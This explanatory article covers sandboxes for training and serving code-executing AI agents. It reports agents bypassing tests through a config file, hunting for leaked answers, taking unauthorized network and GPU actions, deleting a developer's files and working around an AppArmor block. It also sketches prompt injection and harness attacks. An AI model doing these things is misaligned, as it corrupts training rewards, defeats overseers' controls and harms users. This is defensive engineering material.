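# Sandboxes for training and running AI agents that execute code

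## What code-executing agents need from a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a language model can run commands and programs without harming anything outside it. Developers use sandboxes both when training models and when deploying them for users. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) describes the usual form as an Ubuntu Linux system inside a Docker container, with a terminal, a file system and network access. One such environment is easy to set up on a laptop, but training may take hundreds of thousands of them, many running at once, each executing code that no person has read. Most of the engineering problems come from this scale.

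### The agent loop and the training loop

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, developers connect it to a program called the harness, which passes the model's requests to a computer and returns the results. Cheng and colleagues write this out as a short algorithm. The model receives a task and three tools: a shell for commands, a file editor, and a "finish" signal. At each turn, the model chooses a tool call, the sandbox executes it, and the harness adds the call and its output to the history the model reads before its next choice. The loop ends when the model calls "finish" or runs out of turns. Edited files and installed packages stay in place between turns, so later commands usually depend on earlier ones.

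Reinforcement learning runs this loop inside a larger one, which *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. During rollout, the current model attempts a task from start to finish in a sandbox. A grader then scores the attempt using evidence such as exit codes or the share of tests that pass. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices that led to high scores more likely.

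Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, makes several rollouts of the same task and compares each with the others, so it needs several environments per task. *SWE-World* (2026), a fairly small research project, used 32 problems per update with four rollouts of each, or 128 rollouts in total. Large systems also train on finished rollouts while others are still running, which keeps the GPUs busy but means that many sandboxes with unfinished rollouts are open at any moment.

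### Kernels, virtual machines and images

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. An ordinary program can calculate within its own memory, but it cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To open a file, it makes a request to the kernel, called a system call. The processor switches into a privileged mode, and the kernel checks permissions, does the work and returns the result. Linux offers several hundred system calls. Each one exposes some kernel code to whatever program is running, and a bug in that code can let a hostile program take over the kernel and therefore the whole machine.

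A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system, and its system calls go to the same kernel as those of other processes on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software on the physical machine (the host) gives the virtual machine (the guest) what looks like a separate computer, with memory, a disk and a network card, and the processor's hardware helps enforce the separation. Code that takes over the guest's kernel still has to break through the virtualization layer to reach the host.

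Both start from an image, the packaged files that make up the operating system, its libraries and the material for the task. Software engineering tasks tend to need a separate image each, because every repository depends on particular versions of other software. Cheng and colleagues put the storage for thousands of such tasks at up to 6 terabytes. Their tasks were mostly outside software engineering, so they used one general image of about 1.1 gigabytes and let the model install whatever else it needed.

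### One repair task, from request to reward

The standard kind of problem comes from SWE-bench, a public collection of 2,294 software-repair tasks drawn from 12 Python repositories. Each task is based on a real change that fixed a reported issue and modified the project's tests. The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The sample answer in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* changes one line of SymPy, a mathematics library, so that the code catches four types of error instead of three when converting an input.

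*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's sandbox service for training, follows a task of this kind through the system. The training job first requests a sandbox, specifying the image and the amount of CPU and memory, typically 2 virtual CPUs and 8 gigabytes. The agent gets access only after a small program inside the sandbox responds to a health check. The agent runs outside the sandbox and sends commands to it. For the SymPy issue, the agent might search for the conversion function, reproduce the error, edit the line and run a few tests.

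When the agent stops, the trainer compares the repository with its original commit and extracts the difference as a patch. It drops changes to test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. It then opens a second sandbox from the same image, applies the patch and runs the official tests. This keeps out any packages the agent installed or processes it left running in the first sandbox. SWE-bench mainly relies on tests that fail before the real fix and pass after it. If the patch fails them, the reward is zero. The trainer releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner.

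Each attempt therefore uses two sandboxes. In a short validation run of 20 training steps, Yan and colleagues counted 640 gradings and 1,281 sandboxes.

### DSec and the shape of the workload

The best-documented production system is DSec, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described in September 2026. It offers four kinds of sandbox through one Python library.

| Kind | How it runs code | Typical work |
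|---|---|---|
| Function call | Executes a short script in a container that already exists, then cleans up | Contest-style programming problems, compilation, GPU code |
| Container | Starts a separate container that shares a kernel with others | Software repair, general tool use |
| MicroVM | Starts a small Linux virtual machine with its own kernel | Security tasks, computer use |
| Full virtual machine | Boots a complete operating system, with graphics if needed | Android, desktop software |

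A request specifies the kind of sandbox, the image, CPU and memory limits, a lifetime and network rules. Huang and colleagues give a sample request for a container with 4 cores, 4 gigabytes of memory and an idle timeout of 300 seconds. Its network rules allow downloads from Python's package index but block JavaScript's. The library provides similar commands for the different kinds of sandbox, but the caller has to pick the right kind. DSec runs its containers and function calls inside virtual machines, so code that escapes from a container would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical host.

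One unit of the platform has about 160 machines, with 30,000 processor cores and roughly 250 terabytes of memory. It serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, has held over 380,000 at once, and can create more than 5,000 per second, which is over a hundred times the daily average of 35 per second. At peak concurrency, there are around 12 sandboxes per core and about 650 megabytes of physical memory per sandbox.

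Other published training systems report smaller figures. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of tens of thousands of simultaneous containers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) gave every task its own microVM and created over 100,000 sandboxes across all of training and evaluation, fewer than one DSec unit creates in an average hour.

Demand arrives in bursts because a training job needs its whole batch of sandboxes at once. A typical container job on DSec creates thousands of sandboxes, and the largest jobs request up to 32,000 within a short window. Amazon's service shows the same pattern at lower volume. In one set of training runs, creation requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together.

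Sandboxes last far longer than the brief jobs many cloud systems were designed for. Huang and colleagues sampled 30,000 containers and 10,000 microVMs and found median lifetimes of 17.4 minutes for containers and 15.5 minutes for microVMs. The longest-lived 1% of each lasted more than three hours.

For most of that time the processor has little to do, because the sandbox is waiting for the model to decide on its next command. About 90% of DSec's containers and microVMs use, on average, no more than 5% of the CPU they requested. That figure is low partly because the requests are generous, but more direct measurements also show long idle periods. Yan and colleagues traced individual sandboxes and found that they spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model. In controlled runs, *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found CPUs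 idle more than 80% of the time, with sharp peaks in use whenever a tool ran.

An operator can reassign an idle processor to another sandbox. Memory is harder to reassign because it holds files and processes that the agent will need again in a few seconds. DSec has separate mechanisms for sharing and reclaiming memory.

### What the sandbox guards against

Agents can do real damage through simple mistakes. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a text search over the entire file system. The search reached a special file that exposes kernel data, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent ran a command that prints without end, and the stored output grew to tens of gigabytes. On a user's own computer, a mistake can destroy the user's files. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allegedly wiped out a developer's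 work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a type of folder link that can cause a deletion to spread outside the folder where it began. A sandbox would have limited the loss to the files the developer had put inside it.

Outsiders can plant harmful instructions or code in what an agent reads or installs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Installing a malicious software package can run an attacker's code directly, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. Agents have many chances to encounter both. One model that Cheng and colleagues tested, given a chemistry problem, installed Java and then a chemistry library without being told to. A sandbox cannot prevent an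 agent from being deceived, but it can limit what a deceived agent can reach. Any password inside the sandbox and any open network route out of it therefore add to the risk.

Training adds another danger because the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior the designers never intended. DeepSeek's agents searched for leaked answers inside and outside their sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent at Alibaba took unauthorized network and GPU actions during training, which the team first noticed through firewall alerts. The sandbox therefore has to protect the score as well as the machine. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which gives every attempt a fresh sandbox, lists trustworthy rewards among its basic requirements, along with efficient setup and reliable concurrent execution.

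Sandboxes and other tenants, meaning whatever else runs on the same machines, also need to be isolated from each other because either can harm the other. Yan and colleagues found in a live check that an unrelated container on their cluster could issue commands inside their sandboxes. In a grading sandbox, that access could have changed the reward. They have since added an access token and network rules, but their sandboxes still run model-written code as the root user on a shared kernel, and they claim no protection against a malicious co-tenant. That risk may be acceptable on a company's own cluster, but it would be hard to defend in a service open to the public.

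Sandboxes that share CPUs can slow each other down even when none of them is misbehaving. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same installation task in eight sandboxes at once. The task took 54 seconds on average when each sandbox had 16 CPUs reserved, and 66 seconds when all eight shared the same 128 CPUs.

### Training and serving are different jobs

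A company that trains a model chooses the tasks and usually controls the machines. It can keep customers' data out of the sandboxes, so an escape mainly threatens its own cluster and the validity of its experiment. A service that runs agents for users has to separate customers who have no reason to trust one another, and its agents may hold private source code and working passwords.

Sandboxes that serve users need to last longer than training sandboxes because people respond more slowly than models. A training sandbox can be deleted once the attempt has been graded, whereas a user may read the agent's answer and go to lunch before sending another request. In a day of production records covering 35,037 coding-agent sessions, Chang and colleagues found that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, though some ran overnight,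 and the sandbox stayed allocated throughout. An overnight pause is long enough to save the sandbox to disk and free its memory, but a wait of a few seconds for the model is too short. Park and colleagues estimate that, at Amazon's prices for one such service, saving and restoring the sandbox after every tool call would cost more than leaving it on. Training also has long pauses, such as when another job takes over the GPUs, but the training system can detect these interruptions and pause the sandboxes.

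The two also load a cluster differently. Those 35,037 sessions were a full day's use of one application, while DeepSeek's largest jobs request about that many sandboxes in a single burst. Failures also have different consequences. A user whose sandbox crashes loses work and probably complains. In training, the crash may be scored as a failed attempt, and the model then learns from a score that had nothing to do with its code.

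### Four properties in tension

An ideal sandbox would isolate its contents completely, start instantly, use almost no hardware and behave exactly like a real machine. Huang and colleagues note that stronger isolation and a more complete operating system usually bring slower starts and higher overhead. On their system, DSec, a single machine has stably run at least 3,200 containers, or 800 microVMs, which suggests that giving each sandbox its own kernel cuts capacity to about a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of sandbox run different tasks and neither number is a hard limit.

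A sandbox needs fidelity, meaning that it behaves like a real machine, because agents use unmodified build tools, package managers and browsers. Isolation can reduce fidelity. If an operator cuts off the network, a test that needs to download something will fail, and the agent may get no reward for a correct fix.

*SWE-World* gives up almost all fidelity to real execution. One model predicts the output of each command, and another predicts whether the finished patch would pass its tests. This removes the need for a separate container for every task, but the reward is only a prediction, and a model in training may learn to exploit its errors.

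Existing infrastructure also limits the choice. Amazon's team kept ordinary containers partly because giving each sandbox its own microVM would have required direct access to physical machines or running virtual machines inside other virtual machines. DeepSeek runs its own hardware and was able to build all four kinds of sandbox, so its researchers can use a private kernel for a security task and do without one for a routine repair.

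## Containers and process sandboxes

Linux isolates containers with several separate kernel controls rather than a single container feature. Namespaces limit what the programs inside can see, and control groups (cgroups) limit how much of the machine they can use. Capabilities and the seccomp filter limit which operations the kernel will perform for them. Docker combines these controls with an image, but a program can also use them separately, as several coding agents do on developers' own computers.

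### How a container starts

When a training job requests a container, Docker stacks the layers of the image into one directory tree and adds an empty layer on top to hold the sandbox's changes. It passes this tree and a configuration file to runc, the standard program for starting Linux containers.

runc first asks the kernel for a set of new namespaces. Each gives the container its own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share. With its own process namespace, the container can see and stop only its own processes. With its own network namespace, it has private addresses and ports, so a hundred containers can each run a test server on port 8000 without colliding. The mount namespace controls which files exist. There, runc makes the image's directory tree the root of the file system, which leaves the container with no path to the host's files. A user namespace can map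 the container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, but Docker doesn't use one unless the operator turns it on.

Some of the files still visible inside a container are an interface to the kernel. The /proc directory, for example, lists running processes and exposes kernel settings. runc hides some of the most sensitive of these files and makes others read-only.

The container also gets a cgroup, which sets its resource limits. A request for 4 cores and 4 gigabytes of memory typically becomes a quota of 400 milliseconds of processor time per 100-millisecond period, plus a memory ceiling. Processes that use up the quota wait for the next period. If they hit the memory ceiling and the kernel cannot free enough memory, it kills one of them, which may end a test run halfway through. A limit on the number of processes stops a program that endlessly copies itself.

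Linux divides the root user's powers into about 40 capabilities. Under Docker's defaults, runc removes all but 14 of them before the agent's program starts. Those 14 are enough to install packages and change a file's owner, but not to load code into the kernel. runc also installs a seccomp filter, a short program that the kernel runs before every system call. The filter checks the call's number and the raw values passed with it, then allows or refuses the call.

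Many systems add a security module, either AppArmor or SELinux, which checks a request just before the kernel acts on a particular file or connection. Huang and colleagues use AppArmor on the DSec platform to block agents from the platform's logs and internal connections, even when an agent is root inside its container.

### Why containers start fast and pack densely

Starting a container means starting a process, with no second kernel to boot. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online overview, gives typical startup times of under 100 milliseconds for a container and 100 to 500 milliseconds for a microVM. Those figures apply when the image is already on the machine and few other sandboxes are starting.

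Containers also save memory. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, and containers that start from the same image can share one cached copy of a Python library. An idle container needs almost no processor time, because the kernel doesn't schedule its processes. This is how one DSec machine can hold thousands of containers.

### One kernel for every container

The same sharing creates the main security problem. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's cryptography code that affected kernels since 2017. It let an unprivileged program change the cached copies of files it had permission only to read. As Docker (2026) explained, the host and its containers share the page cache, which holds these copies, so an attacker in one container could alter what the host and other containers read.

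The proper fix was to install a new kernel and reboot. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026) describes how Ubuntu's security team first disabled the affected kernel module and then released corrected kernels.

Docker's engineers meanwhile first used seccomp to try to block containers from reaching the flawed code. However, an older system call reaches the same code and passes its arguments through a pointer, which seccomp cannot follow. They then blocked that call entirely, which broke networking in many 32-bit programs. The next release restored the call and relied on AppArmor and SELinux, which can refuse the connection whichever system call requested it. Docker has since blocked other obsolete connection types by default.

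That kind of stopgap works only when ordinary programs can do without the faulty code. GhostLock, a flaw disclosed in July 2026, was in the kernel's locking code, which programs use to make their threads wait for one another. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-010 Locking Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) lists the affected code as present in every standard kernel build. A contributor to Openwall's security mailing list (2026) wrote that there was no good mitigation, because the feature is too basic to turn off. An attacker could use the flaw from inside a container with no special capabilities, according to an AlmaLinux advisory cited in Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root*. Operators had to wait for their Linux distribution to release a patch. In October, Mascellino's *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) reported six more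 flaws, one of which had a working public exploit and no merged fix.

runc has had serious flaws of its own. In November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three, all errors in how runc handled file paths while setting up a container. An attacker could redirect runc to protected files in /proc and from there break out to the host. The maintainers fixed them with more than 20 patches, released in versions 1.2.8 and 1.3.3 and a test version of 1.4.0. Sarai also listed user namespaces as a defense against two of the flaws, and running runc itself without root privileges as a defense against the third.

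These attacks required control over how the container was set up, for example through a malicious image or a Dockerfile, the script from which Docker builds an image. An agent typing commands in a running container did not have that control. A pipeline that builds thousands of task images from public repositories is more exposed, because any of them could contain a malicious Dockerfile. In June, Sarai (2026) announced a milder flaw, *CVE-2026-41579*, that also required a malicious image. It allowed limited changes to the host's files, and Sarai rated its severity 3.3 out of 10.

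User namespaces are only a partial solution, because they let an ordinary user reach parts of the kernel normally reserved for root, and those parts have bugs too. For Dirty Frag, a group of kernel flaws, AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* gives administrators a command that closes one route of attack by turning user namespaces off.

An operator can also undo the isolation with one setting. Docker's "privileged" option gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices. Giving a container access to Docker's control connection is just as dangerous, because a program inside can start a second container with the host's whole disk attached. Operators may be tempted to take either shortcut when a coding task needs Docker. Sarai mentions a developer tool at the software company SUSE that exposed the host's entire device directory to a container.

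Agents can crash a shared kernel without meaning to attack it. During a security exercise on DSec, an agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to a separate target machine, and crashed the kernel. Another agent, blocked by AppArmor from reading protected files, tried an obscure operation that swaps the contents of two files, which corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their access controls do not protect against kernel bugs in general. Their containers run inside virtual machines, so a crash stops every container in that virtual machine but leaves the physical host running. They also separate users from one another, which limits the damage further but means fewer sandboxes per machine.

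In its bulletin on the November runc flaws, *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), Amazon Web Services wrote that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to separate customers. The record of 2026 supports that policy. A company that accepts the risk of relying on containers in its own training cluster needs to patch quickly and keep valuable data and passwords off those machines.

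### Sandboxes on a developer's own computer

A coding agent on a laptop has to work on the developer's real files with the tools already installed there. A container would need its own copy of those tools. A process sandbox runs the agent's commands directly on the laptop and restricts them using the operating system's controls.

Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that runs another program in new namespaces. The sandbox starts with an empty file system, and the caller lists which host directories to add and whether each is writable. Bubblewrap needs no image or background service. It usually doesn't need root access either, because it can use user namespaces, but it may not work where those are turned off.

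Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since 2021, lets a program give up some of its own rights, such as the right to write outside one folder. The program can still see files elsewhere, but the kernel refuses to open them for writing. Any program it starts afterward inherits the restriction, and none can remove it. macOS has no equivalent of Linux namespaces. Its built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, checks a process's file and network operations against a set of rules.

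Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. At first it asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can read files and write inside the project folder, with the network off by default. Commands in the sandbox mostly run without approval, and permission requests fell by 84%. That figure measures how often the agent interrupts its user, so it is better evidence of convenience than of safety.

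Anthropic released the underlying code as sandbox-runtime, which can also wrap the separate tool programs an agent calls. On Linux it puts the program in its own network namespace, and on both Linux and macOS it sends web traffic through proxies that allow only listed destinations. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Codex has combined Landlock, which restricts file writes, with a seccomp filter that blocks network connections.

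These sandboxes restrict the commands that the agent runs, but not the rest of the agent. In Claude Code, the harness runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions and decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can cause the harness to run a command outside the sandbox.

Attackers can also reach the harness before the agent has run anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a downloaded repository included a settings file that made Claude Code run the attacker's command at startup. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying this processing until the user agrees.

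Other gaps follow from the access an agent needs to do its job. Commands that can read most of the disk can also read saved passwords, and then only the network rules stop them from sending those passwords elsewhere. An agent that can edit a project can also delete it. Bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt do not cap memory or processor use as a cgroup does, though Google's nsjail, a similar Linux tool, combines namespaces and seccomp with cgroups. Because the commands run on the user's own kernel, a kernel flaw is as dangerous here as in a container.

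### SWE-MiniSandbox: training without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It is meant for researchers who lack permission to manage containers on their cluster or lack the disk space for large collections of container images.

For each task, the system creates a private directory and a mount namespace. It makes some of the host's system directories available inside, then copies in the repository and the Python packages it needs. It then uses chroot, a Unix command that makes a directory look like the root of the file system, and the agent works there through its own terminal session. The system doesn't create a cgroup for each task, as a container runtime normally would, so the kernel doesn't enforce a separate memory limit on each one.

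Most of the disk savings come from leaving out the operating system. The tasks share a few Python installations, one for each version, and each environment adds a folder of packages, usually about 100 megabytes. Yuan and colleagues build this folder in advance, confirm that the task's tests pass with the known correct fix, and store it as a compressed archive.

Creating a sandbox is then mostly a matter of unpacking files, so the disk becomes the bottleneck when many sandboxes start at once. The system limits how many archives it unpacks at the same time, based on an assumed disk throughput of 2,000 megabytes per second. If unpacking each archive used 100 megabytes per second, the system could unpack 20 at once.

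SWE-smith is a collection of about 50,000 software-repair tasks with bugs written by language models. Its container images occupy 295 gigabytes, while SWE-MiniSandbox's stored environments occupy 13.5 gigabytes, about 5% as much. This comparison somewhat favors SWE-MiniSandbox because it counts all 50,000 tasks. Only about 20,000 passed Yuan and colleagues' check with the standard installation commands, and they left the rest out of training. On SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, storage fell from 605 gigabytes to 89, about 15% of the original size.

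The researchers trained three small models twice, once with each system, to find out whether models learn equally well in the lighter sandbox. Each run used 1,600 SWE-smith tasks, with 128 sandboxes at a time sharing 32 processor cores. They then tested every model on SWE-bench Verified with the official container-based grader.

| Model | Tasks solved before and after training, containers | Tasks solved before and after training, SWE-MiniSandbox | Average setup time, containers | Average setup time, SWE-MiniSandbox |
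|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% | 89 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% | 91 seconds | 24 seconds |
| SWE-agent-7B | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% | 90 seconds | 23 seconds |

The starting scores of the two Qwen models differ because each version was first trained on successful attempts recorded in its own kind of sandbox. The final scores differ by two or three tasks out of 500. The results show no sign that the lighter sandbox harmed learning, but with one training run per model and system, the experiment could easily miss a small effect.

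Setup took 24 seconds, about a quarter as long as with containers but much longer than the milliseconds usually quoted for process sandboxes. Yuan and colleagues found that creating the namespaces, mounts and terminal sessions accounted for 35% of the time in the 3-billion-parameter run, or about 8 seconds per sandbox. They attribute this to many sandboxes competing for the same kernel and processors.

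SWE-MiniSandbox's advantage in setup time shrinks as one machine runs more sandboxes. With 64 sandboxes, setup averaged 11 seconds, against 67 for containers. With 256, it averaged 116 seconds, against 124 for containers, and complete rollouts took 551 seconds, against 431. The containers ran on a separate server, whereas SWE-MiniSandbox shared the training machine. Spreading the 256 sandboxes over two machines reduced setup time to 21 seconds.

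Nine SWE-bench Verified tasks failed many of their tests in SWE-MiniSandbox for reasons the researchers could not easily resolve, so they counted those tasks as passed. They also removed individual tests from six other tasks, and from two repositories whose tests needed network access. When they graded the same patches in SWE-MiniSandbox and in containers, SWE-MiniSandbox accepted every patch that the container grader accepted, plus 7 more from the weaker model and 11 more from the stronger one, all because of these exceptions. The 7 extra patches were almost a tenth of those it accepted from the weaker model. In training, such errors would reward wrong fixes, which is a good reason to drop these tasks or run them in containers, as Yuan and colleagues recommend for tasks with strict system requirements.

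The method also depends on Linux and works best for Python projects that need no special system software. Work on the kernel requires a virtual machine, and tasks involving several networked computers are easier to set up with Docker. Yuan and colleagues advise against using SWE-MiniSandbox for untrusted or possibly malicious code. This restriction is serious because agents in training have already searched for leaked answers, and agents in SWE-MiniSandbox share some host directories with other agents on the same machine.

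### Reused containers and WebAssembly

Even creating a container adds a lot of overhead to a contest-style program that runs for a second. DSec's function-call service, FnCall, avoids this by reusing containers that are already running. Huang and colleagues describe the cleanup after each job as "best-effort", so a file or process from one job might still be there for the next. They use the service for short jobs that need little isolation and no state from earlier commands. For GPU code, FnCall also keeps Python processes ready with their libraries loaded, and it compiles programs on CPUs first so that compilation doesn't occupy a GPU.

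WebAssembly, a compact instruction format originally designed for web browsers, can be lighter still. New instances often start in under a millisecond. The program that runs WebAssembly, called a runtime, gives each WebAssembly program its own block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing outside that block. The WebAssembly program cannot make system calls. It can call only the functions that the developer provides, such as one for reading files in a particular folder.

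Existing Linux programs need to be recompiled to run on WebAssembly, and those that start other programs often fail even then. A WebAssembly version of Python can run SymPy, the mathematics library from the earlier repair example, because SymPy is written in Python. But the agent in that example also used a shell, and many other Python packages contain compiled C code that needs a special build. WebAssembly is therefore better suited to calculations and short data-analysis scripts than to repairing whole repositories.

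Some developers have tried to make Python itself safe by removing its dangerous functions. This is unreliable, because a program can often recover them through other objects in the language. JavaScript engines separate programs well enough for some cloud companies to run different customers' code in one process, but these engines run only JavaScript and WebAssembly.

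## gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

WebAssembly keeps a program away from the host's kernel, but most Linux software needs rebuilding before it can run that way. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, provides the same separation for unmodified Linux programs. It gives each sandbox its own kernel, the Sentry, which is an ordinary program written in Go. The Sentry has its own process table, memory management, file-system code and network software, and it handles the sandbox's system calls itself. Operators can keep their existing container images and only have to configure Docker or Kubernetes to start them with gVisor's runtime, runsc, instead of runc.

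### The path of a system call

Suppose a script in the sandbox calls getpid, the system call that returns its process number. The script's instructions run directly on the processor until it makes the call. Systrap, gVisor's default method of interception, then catches the call with a seccomp filter, the same mechanism Docker uses to refuse certain calls. Bogomolov (2023) describes the next steps in *Releasing Systrap*. The host kernel sends the script's thread a signal, which starts a small piece of gVisor code inside the script's own process. That code copies the request into memory shared with the Sentry. The Sentry finds the process in its table and writes back the number, and the script continues without the host's own getpid code ever running.

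Signals are slow, so Systrap avoids them where it can. On Intel and AMD processors, programs commonly make a system call with two adjacent instructions that take up seven bytes, just enough room for a jump instruction. After catching a call made this way, gVisor overwrites the two instructions with a jump to its own code, so later calls from the same location skip both the filter and the signal.

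gVisor can instead intercept calls with KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. KVM works best on a physical machine. Inside a virtual machine, Systrap is often faster, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*.

Reading a file does involve the host. A separate process, the Gofer, owns the container's files, and the Sentry used to message the Gofer for each operation it could not handle alone. Now, as gVisor's *Filesystem* guide explains, the Gofer by default gives the Sentry a handle to the container's directory, and the Sentry opens files under it directly. This change requires a looser filter on the Sentry's own system calls, but gVisor (2023) reported that it made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast and cut the time taken by a set of more realistic workloads by 12%.

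The Sentry runs its own TCP/IP code and exchanges finished packets with the host through a virtual network card. By default, the Sentry cannot open network connections on the host.

gVisor's *Security Model* sets the rule that no system call passes straight through. When the Sentry needs the host's help, it makes a call of its own, with arguments that the sandboxed program did not write. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found that the Sentry's filter allows 84 different host calls. Docker's default filter allows 361, and the filter on Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, allows 55. In a test that repeatedly loaded two Python data libraries, the Sentry used 41.

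An attacker therefore has to take over the Sentry first, and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few calls can reach. Exploiting Copy Fail, the flaw from April 2026, required a connection to the kernel's cryptography code. A program in gVisor would have had to request that connection from the Sentry, which is not allowed to open one on the host. But an attacker who controlled the Sentry might still have reached the code containing the GhostLock flaw, because the Sentry uses the host's locking calls to make its own threads wait.

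gVisor's separation of programs from the host has small gaps. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that programs in gVisor could see how much memory the host has and read its hardware product name, which on a cloud machine can reveal the provider. gVisor also relies on the host to protect against attacks that exploit the processor and to limit CPU and memory use.

### Which programs slow down

A program that is calculating makes few system calls, and its instructions run directly on the processor. The Sentry has to set up each new page of memory when the program first touches it, but later reads and writes go directly to the hardware. A video encoder therefore runs at close to full speed. A compiler slows down more because it opens, checks and writes thousands of small files, and each operation goes through the Sentry at least once.

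gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains this well, but its graphs are out of date. Replying to Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, the gVisor developer Zach Koopmans wrote that they were about six years old and predated Systrap. More recent figures come from separate tests on different machines, so they give only a rough idea of the overhead.

In a personal benchmark on the blog *a tour of the gvisor front*, hashing a file, which mixes calculation with about 8,000 read calls, took 1.41 times as long under gVisor as under runc. A loop of tiny requests to the Redis database, which does almost nothing except make system calls, took 10.61 times as long. Compiling falls in between. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which promotes a competing product, reports Linux kernel build times that imply gVisor took roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as Docker, depending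 on how one reads its percentages.

The delay gVisor adds can be short even when it slows an operation by a large ratio. *Nanvix* (2026) measured a small web request and its reply at 387 microseconds under gVisor, 240 in a Firecracker microVM and 121 in a plain process. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. gVisor also added about 20–40% overhead to sequential file reads, which hardly affected how quickly the agents answered.

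A coding agent in training uses the file system more heavily, but its sandbox is idle most of the time, waiting for the model. If commands took up 20% of a rollout and gVisor doubled their time, the rollout would last 20% longer. The overhead slows grading proportionally more, because the sandbox runs a test suite from start to finish without waiting for the model.

### Tencent's 74,379 comparisons

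The Sentry might also behave differently from Linux. A correct fix could then fail a test, and the training algorithm would punish it. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) measures how often results differ. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for training agents.

The engineers ran 74,379 tasks from ten coding datasets under both runc and gVisor. They excluded failures unrelated to the choice of runtime and gave the remaining failures to AI coding agents, which compared logs and source code and proposed a cause for each. The engineers then reviewed more than 100 representative cases. The gVisor project has accepted more than ten of their fixes.

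| Dataset | Tasks | Passed under runc | Passed under gVisor, before fixes | Passed under gVisor, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% |
| SWE-bench, tasks outside Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% |
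| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

The fixes raised gVisor's overall pass rate by 1.73 percentage points, or nearly 1,300 tasks. About 90% of that gain came from SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL. The failures were concentrated in a few repositories, so a single fix could make hundreds of tasks pass.

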